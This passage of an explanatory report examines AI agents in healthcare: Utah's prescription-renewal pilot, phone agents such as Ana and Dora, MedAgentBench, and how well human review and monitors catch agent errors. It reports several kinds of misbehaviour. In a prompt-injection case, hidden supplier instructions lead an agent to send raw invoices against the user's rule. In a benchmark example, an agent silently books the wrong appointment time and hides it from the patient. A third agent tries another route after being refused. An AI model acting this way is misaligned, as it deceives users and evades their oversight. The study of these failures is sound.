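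The memorandum sets out three options. The strictest would let the agent renew a prescription only if Doctronic had obtained the patient's health record or the patient had agreed to a free video visit. The most lenient would change nothing. The office recommended the middle option, which requires Doctronic to suggest both the record and the visit, and to note the reason if the patient declines, but still allows it to renew the prescription.

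The strict option would have given a free video visit to patients with no useful record to retrieve, so it would have excluded only those who refused the visit or couldn't manage it. This weakens the main argument against a strict rule, which is that it would exclude the people who most need the service. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and these patients may have no useful record.

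The office also argued that a strict rule would add little safety, because doctors approve every renewal in phase one and the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine lab monitoring. Neither reason is very convincing. The doctors can't see the missing records either, and once phase one ends they will no longer approve renewals in advance. The drug list also includes metformin, which the memorandum itself gives as an example of a drug for which kidney tests matter.

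### Tighter rules for risky drugs

The memorandum proposes extra precautions for several drugs already on the list, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns:

- **Flecainide**, which treats an irregular heartbeat, should come off the list, and so should similar drugs.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent blood clots, can cause serious bleeding. The agent should ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations before each renewal, and escalate if the patient answers yes to anything. The first renewal should last 30 days, and the patient should see a doctor after about 90. Current lab results should be on file before each renewal.
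- **Prednisone and similar steroids** should never get an automatic renewal for a short course. Long-term users of prednisone should see a doctor after 60 days and then every three months.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, should require a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a visit to a doctor after 90.

Software can check whether a lab result is on file or a visit has taken place, so Doctronic could have it block a renewal until that condition is met. The questions about bleeding are weaker protection because they depend on the patient noticing and reporting the signs.

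The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service. Under those terms, the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice," using the service created no doctor–patient relationship, and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and stop applying the other two provisions to prescription renewals, because the agent was in effect exercising a doctor's judgement.

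At least some of these changes went ahead. The state's slides list one drug removed, a clearer process for certain other drugs, stronger requirements on health records and new terms on liability. The November draft law would go further and forbid any such agreement from waiving malpractice liability.

### The call for suspension

Utah's medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started. Perrone dates the board's formal letter of objection to March, but the letter itself (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026) is dated 20 April. The earlier date probably reflects a March meeting at which members voiced their frustration to Zach Boyd, the head of the AI office. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) describes that meeting.

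Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which called for the state to suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion. They argued that every renewal is a medical decision, since a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or check whether the drug still works. Without this reassessment, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

Smith also pointed to the blood thinners on the list, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This is a good argument for regular visits, which the pilot requires, but a weaker one against the agent in particular, because a doctor who renews a prescription without seeing the patient could miss the same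 ulcer.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 21 April 2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal. They invited the board to examine the results and help assess future proposals, but complained that it had written its letter outside a public meeting. A month later, the board met in public and voted unanimously to ratify the letter.

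The state's reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it doesn't settle whether the pilot should enter phase two, when this safeguard ends. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that backed the suspension, objected that human review would become occasional instead of continuous in that phase.

The head of the Utah Medical Association told MedPage Today that the programme was "completely inappropriate". The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, also expressed concern in a June letter to the board, but asked it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. By August, the AI office and the board had set up a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare.

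Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, viewed the design more favourably. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, including the early review by doctors and the automatic escalation of difficult cases. According to TechTarget's summary, she is concerned that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries, and that once people have accepted a system, its maker may change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic already hopes to add more drugs, possibly including injectable diabetes drugs.

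An outside security test also found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, but the AI office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

### The cost of not renewing

One argument for the pilot is that running out of medicine is dangerous too. Researchers have linked the failure to take prescribed drugs to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and to $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable health spending. In Utah, a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and, according to Doctronic's application, all but five counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. An agent that renews a blood pressure prescription in minutes, at any hour, could prevent some gaps in treatment.

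These totals greatly overstate what faster renewals could achieve. Many people stop taking a drug because they dislike it, forget it or feel well without it. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from trouble getting the prescription, but he included people who can't afford the medicine, and a quick renewal wouldn't help them pay for it.

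The pilot hasn't yet shown that it helps patients take their medicine more regularly. After three months, the AI office said it had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough questions about medical history. Pavelle says many patients return to renew a second or third prescription, which suggests they find the service convenient. But they might otherwise have got their renewal from a doctor a few days later.

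If most users are like that, even a few bad renewals could outweigh the health benefits. But if many would have gone without their drugs, the pilot could do more good than harm despite some mistakes. To tell which is true, the state would need to know how many users had run out of medicine or were about to, and what they would have done without the pilot.

### The FDA stands aside

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, as Doctronic's contract states. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, could therefore have challenged the pilot. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. This leaves most of the oversight to Utah, but it doesn't mean the FDA has tested the agent or found it safe.

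Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but he thinks such systems should meet standards comparable to doctors' years of training and exams. Utah is considering something similar. Under one long-term model in its slides, the FDA would evaluate an AI's training, and the system would then complete a "digital residency" under state supervision.

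The programme is growing. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three other companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI) and reports that two large health systems (Intermountain and University of Utah Health) have signed on. The state has also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

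## Patient calls and hospital records

Agents still rarely decide on prescriptions. More often, they phone patients to remind them about a test, ask how they are recovering or book an appointment. Researchers are also testing agents in the electronic health record, where hospital staff look up results, order tests and write referrals.

### Two million conversations at WellSpan

WellSpan, which runs nine hospitals in central Pennsylvania, uses a phone agent called Ana that it developed with Hippocratic AI, a company that makes healthcare agents. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), Hippocratic AI's own account of its system, reports that Ana held nearly two million conversations between September 2024 and September 2025. By July 2026, Ana was handling more than 160,000 calls a month, according to WellSpan (2026).

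Many patients don't stay on the line. In one campaign, Ana phoned 11,000 patients to tell them that their mammograms were normal. It reached 5,019 of them and completed the conversation with 2,734, about a quarter of the total. In another, it offered coaching to 1,627 patients who had agreed to calls about preparing for a colonoscopy, and 31% completed a full conversation. Only 460 of these patients rated Ana. They gave it an average of 8.65 out of 10, but those who hung up early probably liked it less.

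Ana also books more than half of the primary care appointments that WellSpan schedules by phone. Booking changes records in the scheduling system, and Hippocratic AI's software can check those records to confirm that the appointment exists and correct any mismatch during the call. The company reports that its main model made booking errors 13.7% of the time on its own and 0.1% of the time when used with the rest of the system.

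Both organisations benefit if Ana looks good. Chief Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that WellSpan had invested in Hippocratic AI.

### Error rates by severity

Hippocratic AI has published the largest set of clinical judgements on such calls. Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, reports in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* that 6,234 American nurses and doctors evaluated 307,038 calls with the agent. They talked to it as a patient would and flagged anything that worried them. The company's nurses then reviewed the flagged calls and judged how much harm the advice could have done, and doctors decided the difficult cases.

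Mukherjee and colleagues give these results for four versions of the system, called Polaris, and for human clinicians:

| | Correct advice | Wrong but harmless | Minor harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris 1 | 93.23% | 4.55% | 1.83% | 0.32% | 0.06% |
| Polaris 2 | 98.75% | 1.02% | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Polaris 3 | 99.38% | 0.55% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Polaris 4 | 99.90% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
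| Human clinicians | 81.16% | 14.72% | 4.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The harm columns show what harm reviewers thought the advice could have caused, since nobody in a test call was ill. The figures for Polaris 2 and 3 match those Bhimani reported from test calls, but Mukherjee and colleagues describe the Polaris 4 figure as covering all connected calls. If that includes calls with real patients, part of the improvement could come from easier conversations, because a nurse testing an agent will try harder to find its mistakes than a patient with a simple question, such as where to park. Bhimani also gave a different figure for Polaris 1, 96.79%, so the company seems to have recalculated some results.

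The comparison with clinicians is even harder to interpret. Reviewers judged nearly a fifth of the clinicians' advice to be wrong, but the reviewers may have been strict, or the clinicians may have been unfamiliar with the task. The result therefore doesn't establish that nurses on the phone make almost 200 times as many mistakes as Ana.

A rate of 0.00% can still include some severe errors, since anything below 0.005% rounds to zero. At WellSpan's current volume, a rate just under 0.005% would produce about eight calls with severe errors a month.

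Hippocratic AI's agents pass very few calls to people. In August 2025, they escalated 0.77% of connected calls, down from 3.4% two months earlier. The August figure includes 0.26% that needed a person immediately, and the rest needed a review within 24 hours. The company presents the fall as a reduction in unnecessary transfers, and its reported rate of escalation errors also fell, from 0.32% to 0.07%. But if all the August errors were calls that should have been escalated and weren't, the agents missed roughly one in 12 of the calls that needed escalation. Reviewers classed all the errors as harmless.

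### A cataract call checked against a clinician's call

A much smaller Dutch study gives better evidence about real patients, because clinicians also phoned and examined the people the system had called. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested Dora, a phone system made by the British company Ufonia. Some of the study's authors work for Ufonia.

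The version of Dora in this study was simpler than Ana. It followed a fixed script about redness, pain, poor vision, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across the eye), and a classifier sorted each answer into a category. If it couldn't understand an answer, it asked again, up to twice. It then recommended either no review or a review by a clinician, with missing information counting as a reason for review.

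The study included 105 patients, with an average age of 72, who had uncomplicated cataract surgery in Maastricht. Dora phoned them one week and four weeks after the operation. Clinicians who didn't know its conclusions listened to the recordings and made their own decisions. The patients also had their normal care, which was usually a phone call from a clinician in the first week and a hospital visit in the fourth.

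| First week | Patients | Flagged as a possible concern |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | 100 | 56 |
| Clinician listening to Dora's recording | 100 | 44 |
| Dora, patients who also got a clinician's call | 87 | 51 |
| Clinician who phoned them | 87 | 1 |

Dora flagged the one patient whose treatment the clinician changed. That gives it a sensitivity of 100%, but a single patient is almost no evidence that it would catch the next one. It also flagged 50 patients whom the clinician found to be fine. A clinic that relied on Dora could skip calling the 36 patients Dora cleared but would still have to call the other 51.

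Most of these false alarms don't seem to come from misunderstanding the patient, since clinicians who heard the same recordings wanted a review nearly as often. The clinicians on the phone could resolve a doubt at once by asking a follow-up question, such as whether the floaters had been there before the operation. They also used a stricter standard, counting only patients who needed a change in treatment or an extra visit.

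The hospital visit four weeks after surgery revealed four patients who needed a change in care and whom Dora had missed. Three had inflammation but no symptoms, and one of them also had a piece of the old lens left in the eye. The fourth had double vision caused by the other eye. The clinicians who listened to the calls missed these patients too. Wanten and colleagues conclude that Dora can replace a routine phone call but not the final examination.

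### From 12 scripted patients to 105 real ones

Before the study, a bilingual clinician tested Dora by playing 12 scripted patients in both Dutch and English. Dora identified redness, pain, floaters and flashing lights correctly every time, but each language version once failed to capture an answer about vision. About 92% of Dora's decisions about care were correct.

With real patients, Dora's decisions matched those of the clinicians who heard the recordings 88% of the time in the first week and 83% in the fourth. So the scripted test predicted fairly well how Dora would classify what people told it. It didn't show how many healthy patients would say something that sounded like a problem, or that some patients with a problem would have nothing to report.

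It also missed a failure in the way Dora repeats questions, because a scripted patient gives the same answer when asked again. Six patients in the first week had new floaters. Dora failed to recognise what two of them said, so it repeated the question, as designed. Both then said no, and Dora recorded that they had no new floaters. They may have thought the repeated question was about something else, or wanted to get on with the call.

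Patients may do worse with Dora in practice than the study suggests, because some people who expected to find the calls difficult declined to take part.

### Do the calls make patients healthier?

The few randomised trials have tested older or broader systems, and their results are modest. *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in people with an irregular heartbeat who had been treated at a Sydney hospital. Over six months, 82 patients were due to receive seven automated calls and 21 received only their usual care. Quality of life improved by two points more in the call group on a 100-point scale, but the true difference could lie between eight points worse and 12 points better.

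The researchers planned to recruit 385 patients but stopped at 103 after another company bought the supplier of the calls. Patients still in the programme got the remaining material by text message and email instead. The calls dated from 2021 and followed a decision tree, so the trial provides little evidence about agents built on today's language models.

*Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease* reports a more encouraging result. Patients with the system were more likely to attend a follow-up appointment (86.4% against 72.6%), and similar numbers in each group had adverse events. But the system used questionnaires as well as phone calls, and only about half of its 5,498 call attempts reached someone.

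Agents can also collect information that a clinic would otherwise lack. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had an agent phone 2,000 older adults with high blood pressure and ask for a recent reading or guide them through taking a new one. It reached 85% of them, and 60% of those gave a valid reading during the call, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Emory Healthcare enlists AI agents for at-home cardiac care*. These roughly 1,000 readings raised Emory's score on a quality measure, but reporting a reading doesn't in itself improve a patient's health. One of the researchers was from Guidehealth, a company in Dallas, according to HealthDay's *Voice based AI enables collection of BP measurements at home* (2025).

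A hospital may not need an agent for simple reminders. University of Pennsylvania's *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments* describes a randomised trial of recorded calls to patients who were likely to miss their appointments. The calls had a menu for confirming, cancelling or rescheduling. The team had asked 186 patients why they missed an appointment, and the most common answer was that they hadn't known about it.

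### Looking up magnesium, ordering potassium

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), built at Stanford University, is the standard test for agents that work with medical records. Two doctors wrote its 300 tasks. The simulated record system holds about 785,000 entries for 100 patients, taken from real Stanford records with identifying details removed. The agent has nine tools, including ones for searching lab results and ordering drugs, and up to eight rounds to finish each task.

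In half the tasks, the agent only has to read. For example, a doctor asks for a patient's most recent magnesium level from the past 24 hours. The agent also gets the current time, 10:15 on 13 November 2023, and the hospital's code for magnesium. It then has to:

1. search the patient's lab results for that code
2. ignore any result from before 10:15 the previous day
3. take the latest one that remains and express it in the right unit
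4. return a single number, or −1 if there was no test in that period.

The main risk is that the agent will overlook the time limit. If the last test was two days ago, the agent will find a valid result that it must not report because it is too old.

In the other half, the agent may have to change the record. One doctor asks it to check a patient's potassium and order a supplement if the level is below a threshold. The hospital's rule is to give 10 units of potassium by mouth for every 0.1 that the level is below 3.5. If the threshold is also 3.5 and the latest result is 3.1, the agent has to find that result, work out that it is 0.4 short, and order 40 units for the right patient with the right drug code. If the result is 3.6, it should order nothing.

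The two tasks start with nearly the same steps, but a mistake in those steps has different consequences. A doctor who gets a surprising magnesium level can look it up again, but an agent that misreads a potassium level of 3.1 as 2.1 will order 140 units instead of 40. Too much potassium can disturb the heartbeat, as can too little.

### Reading scores and ordering scores

Jiang and colleagues tested 12 models that were current in early 2025. These are four of them:

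| | All tasks | Reading only | Changing the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.7% | 85.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 72.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.0% | 52.7% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 51.3% | 38.7% | 64.0% |

Nine of the 12 did better at reading, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals could start with tasks of that kind. That is sensible because the stakes are lower, but the scores don't prove that ordering is harder in itself, because tasks that end in an order tend to have more steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed every one-step task, 82% of the two-step tasks and 23% of those with three or more. If its chance of error had been the same at each step, it would have completed about 74% of the three-step tasks, so the longer tasks must also have been harder in some other way.

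The scoring was also strict about format. An agent that answered "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%" failed because the scoring program accepted only the number. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 54% of cases. Better scaffolds could prevent many of these formatting failures. They are also among the least dangerous failures, because a hospital's software would reject a badly formatted order.

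In other ways, the test was lenient. The agents' orders never reached the simulated record. A program checked the contents, and the agent was always told that a readable order had succeeded, so it never had to deal with a rejected one. Jiang and colleagues also report only single-attempt scores. They argue that a clinic can't tolerate even one wrong action. That justifies avoiding pass@k, but it also supports reporting pass^k just as strongly.

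According to *Medmarks* (2026), a second version adds 300 multi-step tasks to test whether agents can handle unfamiliar workflows. In *PhysicianBench*, a newer test based on real consultations, Liu, Mohiuddin and Vemu (2026) gave agents real patient records and divided the work into 670 checkpoints, each verified by a program. The best of 12 models completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt, and no open-source model completed more than 19%. These results suggest that the earlier test made the job look easier than it is, though they date from May 2026 and the best current models may do better.

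Even a good assistant in the record may not change much for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where some clinicians had a language model inside the record that advised them but didn't act on its own. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the other patients, with no significant difference after adjustment. The help was safe, but any benefit was probably modest.

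### When the agent does nothing

If a shop's agent forgets a refund, the customer will usually complain because they are waiting for the money. But a patient with low potassium may not know that it was tested, let alone that an agent should have ordered a supplement. The record will also look normal, since it contains no wrong entry.

MedAgentBench can detect this kind of omission only because the doctor has told the agent to check the potassium. *ClinEnv* (2026), another test of agents in medical records, points out that MedAgentBench's tasks are specified in advance and don't arise from caring for a patient over time. Part of the job on a ward is noticing that a test is due, and an agent could score 100% on MedAgentBench without ever doing so.

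Real records are also messier than the ones Jiang and colleagues used. They removed diagnoses with missing details and procedures without a code, and filled in "one" where an order gave no quantity. In a real record, as in Utah, a drug that a doctor has stopped may still look active, and an agent that doesn't read the doctor's note will miss the contradiction. An agent that notices it has to either decide which entry to believe or ask someone.

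An agent that phones patients may miss information in their voices. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) examines recordings of calls made by an agent in use at eye clinics. Most of the researchers work for Ufonia. The agent turns speech into text and reasons over the text, so it loses the patient's tone of voice. In two of the calls, patients answered "Some of the time", and listeners judged one patient to be frustrated and the other not.

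A frustrated patient may give curt answers or hang up before mentioning a symptom. One- or two-word replies made up about 59% of what patients said in more than 2,000 calls. In 30 calls that the researchers examined closely, frustrated patients gave 39 one-word replies. Five AI models that read only the transcripts each identified the frustration in three or four of them. Staff who relied on such a model to choose which calls to review would not hear the rest.

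Letting the model hear the call doesn't reliably solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 23 of the 39 when it heard the recordings and was told to pay attention to how the patient spoke, but only four without those instructions. Three of the five models, including the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, were less accurate overall with audio than with text. The researchers sought out calls with unhappy patients, so the numbers don't show how common frustration is.

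Some wrong actions are as hard for a patient to notice as an omission. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for agents that book appointments and request refills, gives an example in its scoring rules. A patient agrees to a 2:30 p.m. appointment, but the booking tool returns an error and the agent books 9:30 a.m. instead. The agent doesn't tell the patient, who will arrive five hours late.

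## How much human checking an agent needs

A clinic could catch booking mistakes by having a person confirm each appointment before the agent books it, but this would take much of the work the clinic wanted to save. Reading a few of the previous day's calls would take less time, but would probably reveal a mistake too late to help the patient. Organisations can choose from six main kinds of check, or combine them.

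| Check | Main cost | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Staff time on every case, and a wait for the customer | Any mistake the request reveals | Mistakes the request doesn't reveal, or that a tired reviewer overlooks |
| A person approves actions above a threshold | Staff time on a few cases | Large or irreversible mistakes | Small mistakes, however many |
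| The agent escalates when unsure | Staff time on those cases | Cases the agent finds doubtful | Confident mistakes |
| The customer asks for a person | Staff time on those cases | Mistakes the customer notices and minds | Mistakes the customer can't see or benefits from |
| Staff review a sample afterwards | Staff time on a fixed share of cases | Mistakes that recur | Rare mistakes, and harm already done |
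| Software enforces fixed limits | Programming, and some valid requests refused | Breaches of any rule a program can test | Permitted actions that are wrong for this customer |

If an agent refunds the wrong one of two water bottles, software lets the refund through because it is below any sensible cap and the amount matches the order. The agent doesn't escalate because it hasn't detected a problem. If both bottles cost the same, the customer has no reason to complain. A person asked to approve "refund $20 on order 1234" would probably agree, unless the request also included the customer's message.

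Fixed limits are much better than human checking at stopping a $2,000 refund for a $20 bottle. They cost almost nothing per case and work equally well at any hour. But a cap on each refund doesn't stop an agent from issuing 50 small ones to the same person, so a shop also needs a limit on the total.

No form of approval catches an omission. If an agent fails to order potassium for a patient who needs it, there is no order for anyone to approve. Sampled review can find the mistake, but only if the sample includes cases in which the agent did nothing.

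### How many cases to check

Suppose staff check 250 cases and find no serious error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is roughly

*p* = 3/*n*.

Utah's contract set its first phase at 250 patients. Even if that phase had produced no serious errors, the true rate could still plausibly have been as high as 1.2%. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 cases a day would make 120 serious errors a day. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error, and ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000.

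After launch, staff can check a random sample of cases to find recurring kinds of mistakes, but they will miss most individual errors. If an agent handles 10,000 cases a day with a 1% error rate, it makes about 100 errors a day. Staff who check 10% of the cases will see about ten of those errors, leaving about 90 uncorrected. When they find a recurring mistake, they can search the records for similar cases and fix the cause.

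If staff sample a share *s* of cases and the agent makes the same kind of error *k* times, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. With a 10% sample, that chance is about 52% after seven errors and reaches 90% after 22. Seven unnoticed errors may be tolerable in refunds for water bottles but not in prescriptions.

A company can improve its chance of finding an error by using the same number of checks to cover more of the risky cases. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 cases are refunds above $200, and staff have time to review 1,000 cases. The table shows their chance of seeing at least one of seven errors of the same kind.

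| How staff use 1,000 reviews | Seven errors in large refunds | Seven errors in other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of everything | 52% | 52% |
| Half the large refunds, 8% of the rest | 99% | 44% |
| All the large refunds, 5% of the rest | 100% | 32% |

The second plan almost guarantees that staff will notice a recurring error in large refunds, and it reduces their chance of noticing one elsewhere by only eight percentage points. The third plan adds little beyond letting staff see every large refund and correct each mistake. If they are going to check every large refund, they might as well do so before the money is sent.

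### Reviewers who say yes

All these calculations assume that a reviewer who looks at an error will recognise it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half the requests broke a rule the agent's user had set.

In one example, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved the auditor and the file has an ordinary name. Reviewers who saw a conventional prompt, which described only the next action, approved 55% of the requests that broke a rule. They took a median of 16 seconds per decision.

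Ordinary users are also lenient when they supervise an agent working for them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven. Some of the seven were hardly objectionable, and 88% of this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the actions that went too far.

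Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Overall, they blocked only 40% of such actions. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but setting them up took time, and the group saw no reliable time saving. Yan recruited part of this group later than the others, which may have affected the comparison.

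Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts, and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were fine. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, also suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent then tried another route to the same goal.

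*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. All the reports involve damage, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented it.

### Doctors and bankers

Professionals can miss an AI's errors even in their own field. In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe, yet Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error.

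Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced people too, though less than inexperienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. An agent's real successes might lead people to trust it in the same way before its first serious mistake.

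Reviewers are also more likely to accept an AI's wrong answer when they think its sources support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

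The AI still did more good than harm in that study. It led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, harmful changes slightly outnumbered useful ones, by 38 to 29 in 560 assessments. The harmful changes make up about 7% of all assessments. That is lower than in the mammogram results, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the 560 assessments include every case in which the AI was right. Calculated the same way, the rate of harmful changes for Chanda and colleagues' doctors is 3%.

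The largest experiment in finance involved 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany, who made lending and hiring decisions with advice from an AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that the participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that, in interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Discrimination is also hard to see in a single case, because a refusal may look reasonable on its own, so a bank would need to analyse many decisions together to find it.

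If reviewers miss half the errors in the cases they check, a 10% sample catches only as many errors as a 5% sample checked perfectly. The chance of noticing at least one of seven errors of the same kind falls from 52% to 30%, and the chance of noticing at least one of 22 falls from 90% to 68%. The 3/*n* rule becomes 6/*n*, so even with no reported errors in 250 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 2.4%. A company can estimate what share of errors its reviewers miss by adding known errors to their queue, as these experiments did.

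Nearly all this evidence comes from exercises in which nobody could get hurt. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their actual work. A doctor responsible for a real patient may read more carefully, or may have less time to read.

### Can better design fix this?

Defenders of human review reply that most approval prompts are badly designed, and some evidence supports them. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved 55% of rule-breaking requests when they saw a conventional prompt. They approved 33% when the prompt also showed the user's original rule and the agent's earlier steps in order, and 24% when it also linked those steps to their combined consequence, although the difference between the last two results could be due to chance. Decisions took a median of 33 seconds with the last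 version, twice as long as with the conventional prompt.

Approving 10,000 actions a day at 16 seconds each takes about 45 hours, the work of six to seven people on seven-hour days. At 33 seconds each, it takes about 13 people. Reviewers with the better prompt also refused more valid requests, 14% instead of 8%. At these rates, if 100 of the 10,000 actions were wrong, reviewers with the better prompt would stop about 31 more of them but also refuse nearly 600 more valid ones. Reviewers who see one bad request in 100, rather than one in two, would probably refuse fewer valid requests, but they might also miss more bad ones.

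Warnings about particular cases help too. Two randomised trials gave AI-trained doctors six cases each, with optional advice from ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that planting errors in the advice for half the cases lowered the doctors' scores by 14 points after adjustment, even though all 44 had 20 hours of AI training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received advice with planted errors. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, which is about half the loss in the first trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

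Specialists can also be good reviewers. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of an AI's responses. They usually noticed these, and the AI and cardiologists together made fewer errors overall.

Review can therefore work, but it takes time, information and expertise, and a company that reviews every action this way may save little by using an agent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI-drafted messages to patients, and Preum, one of the researchers, warns that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor". Adapting the drafts to each doctor's style reduced editing by 26%, so a company may sometimes save more by improving the agent's work than by speeding up the review.

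Software can do part of the reviewing. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. In a test, it detected 89% of 120 rule-breaking steps. When it could block actions, one agent did something unsafe in 5% of runs, down from 43%. No group of reviewers did as well, although their test wasn't directly comparable.

### When the agent decides to ask

Escalation is cheaper than approving everything because the agent chooses which cases a person sees. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the choice as a trade-off between two costs. If the agent acts, it risks the cost of an error. If it escalates, the company pays for a person's time. Escalation is worthwhile when

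chance of error > cost of a person's time / cost of an error.

If a person's time costs $4 per case and a wrong refund costs $80 on average, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%. If service staff would get 3% of these cases wrong, the threshold rises to 8%. For a prescription, if a doctor's time costs $40 and an error costs $40,000, the threshold is 0.1% before allowing for doctors' mistakes.

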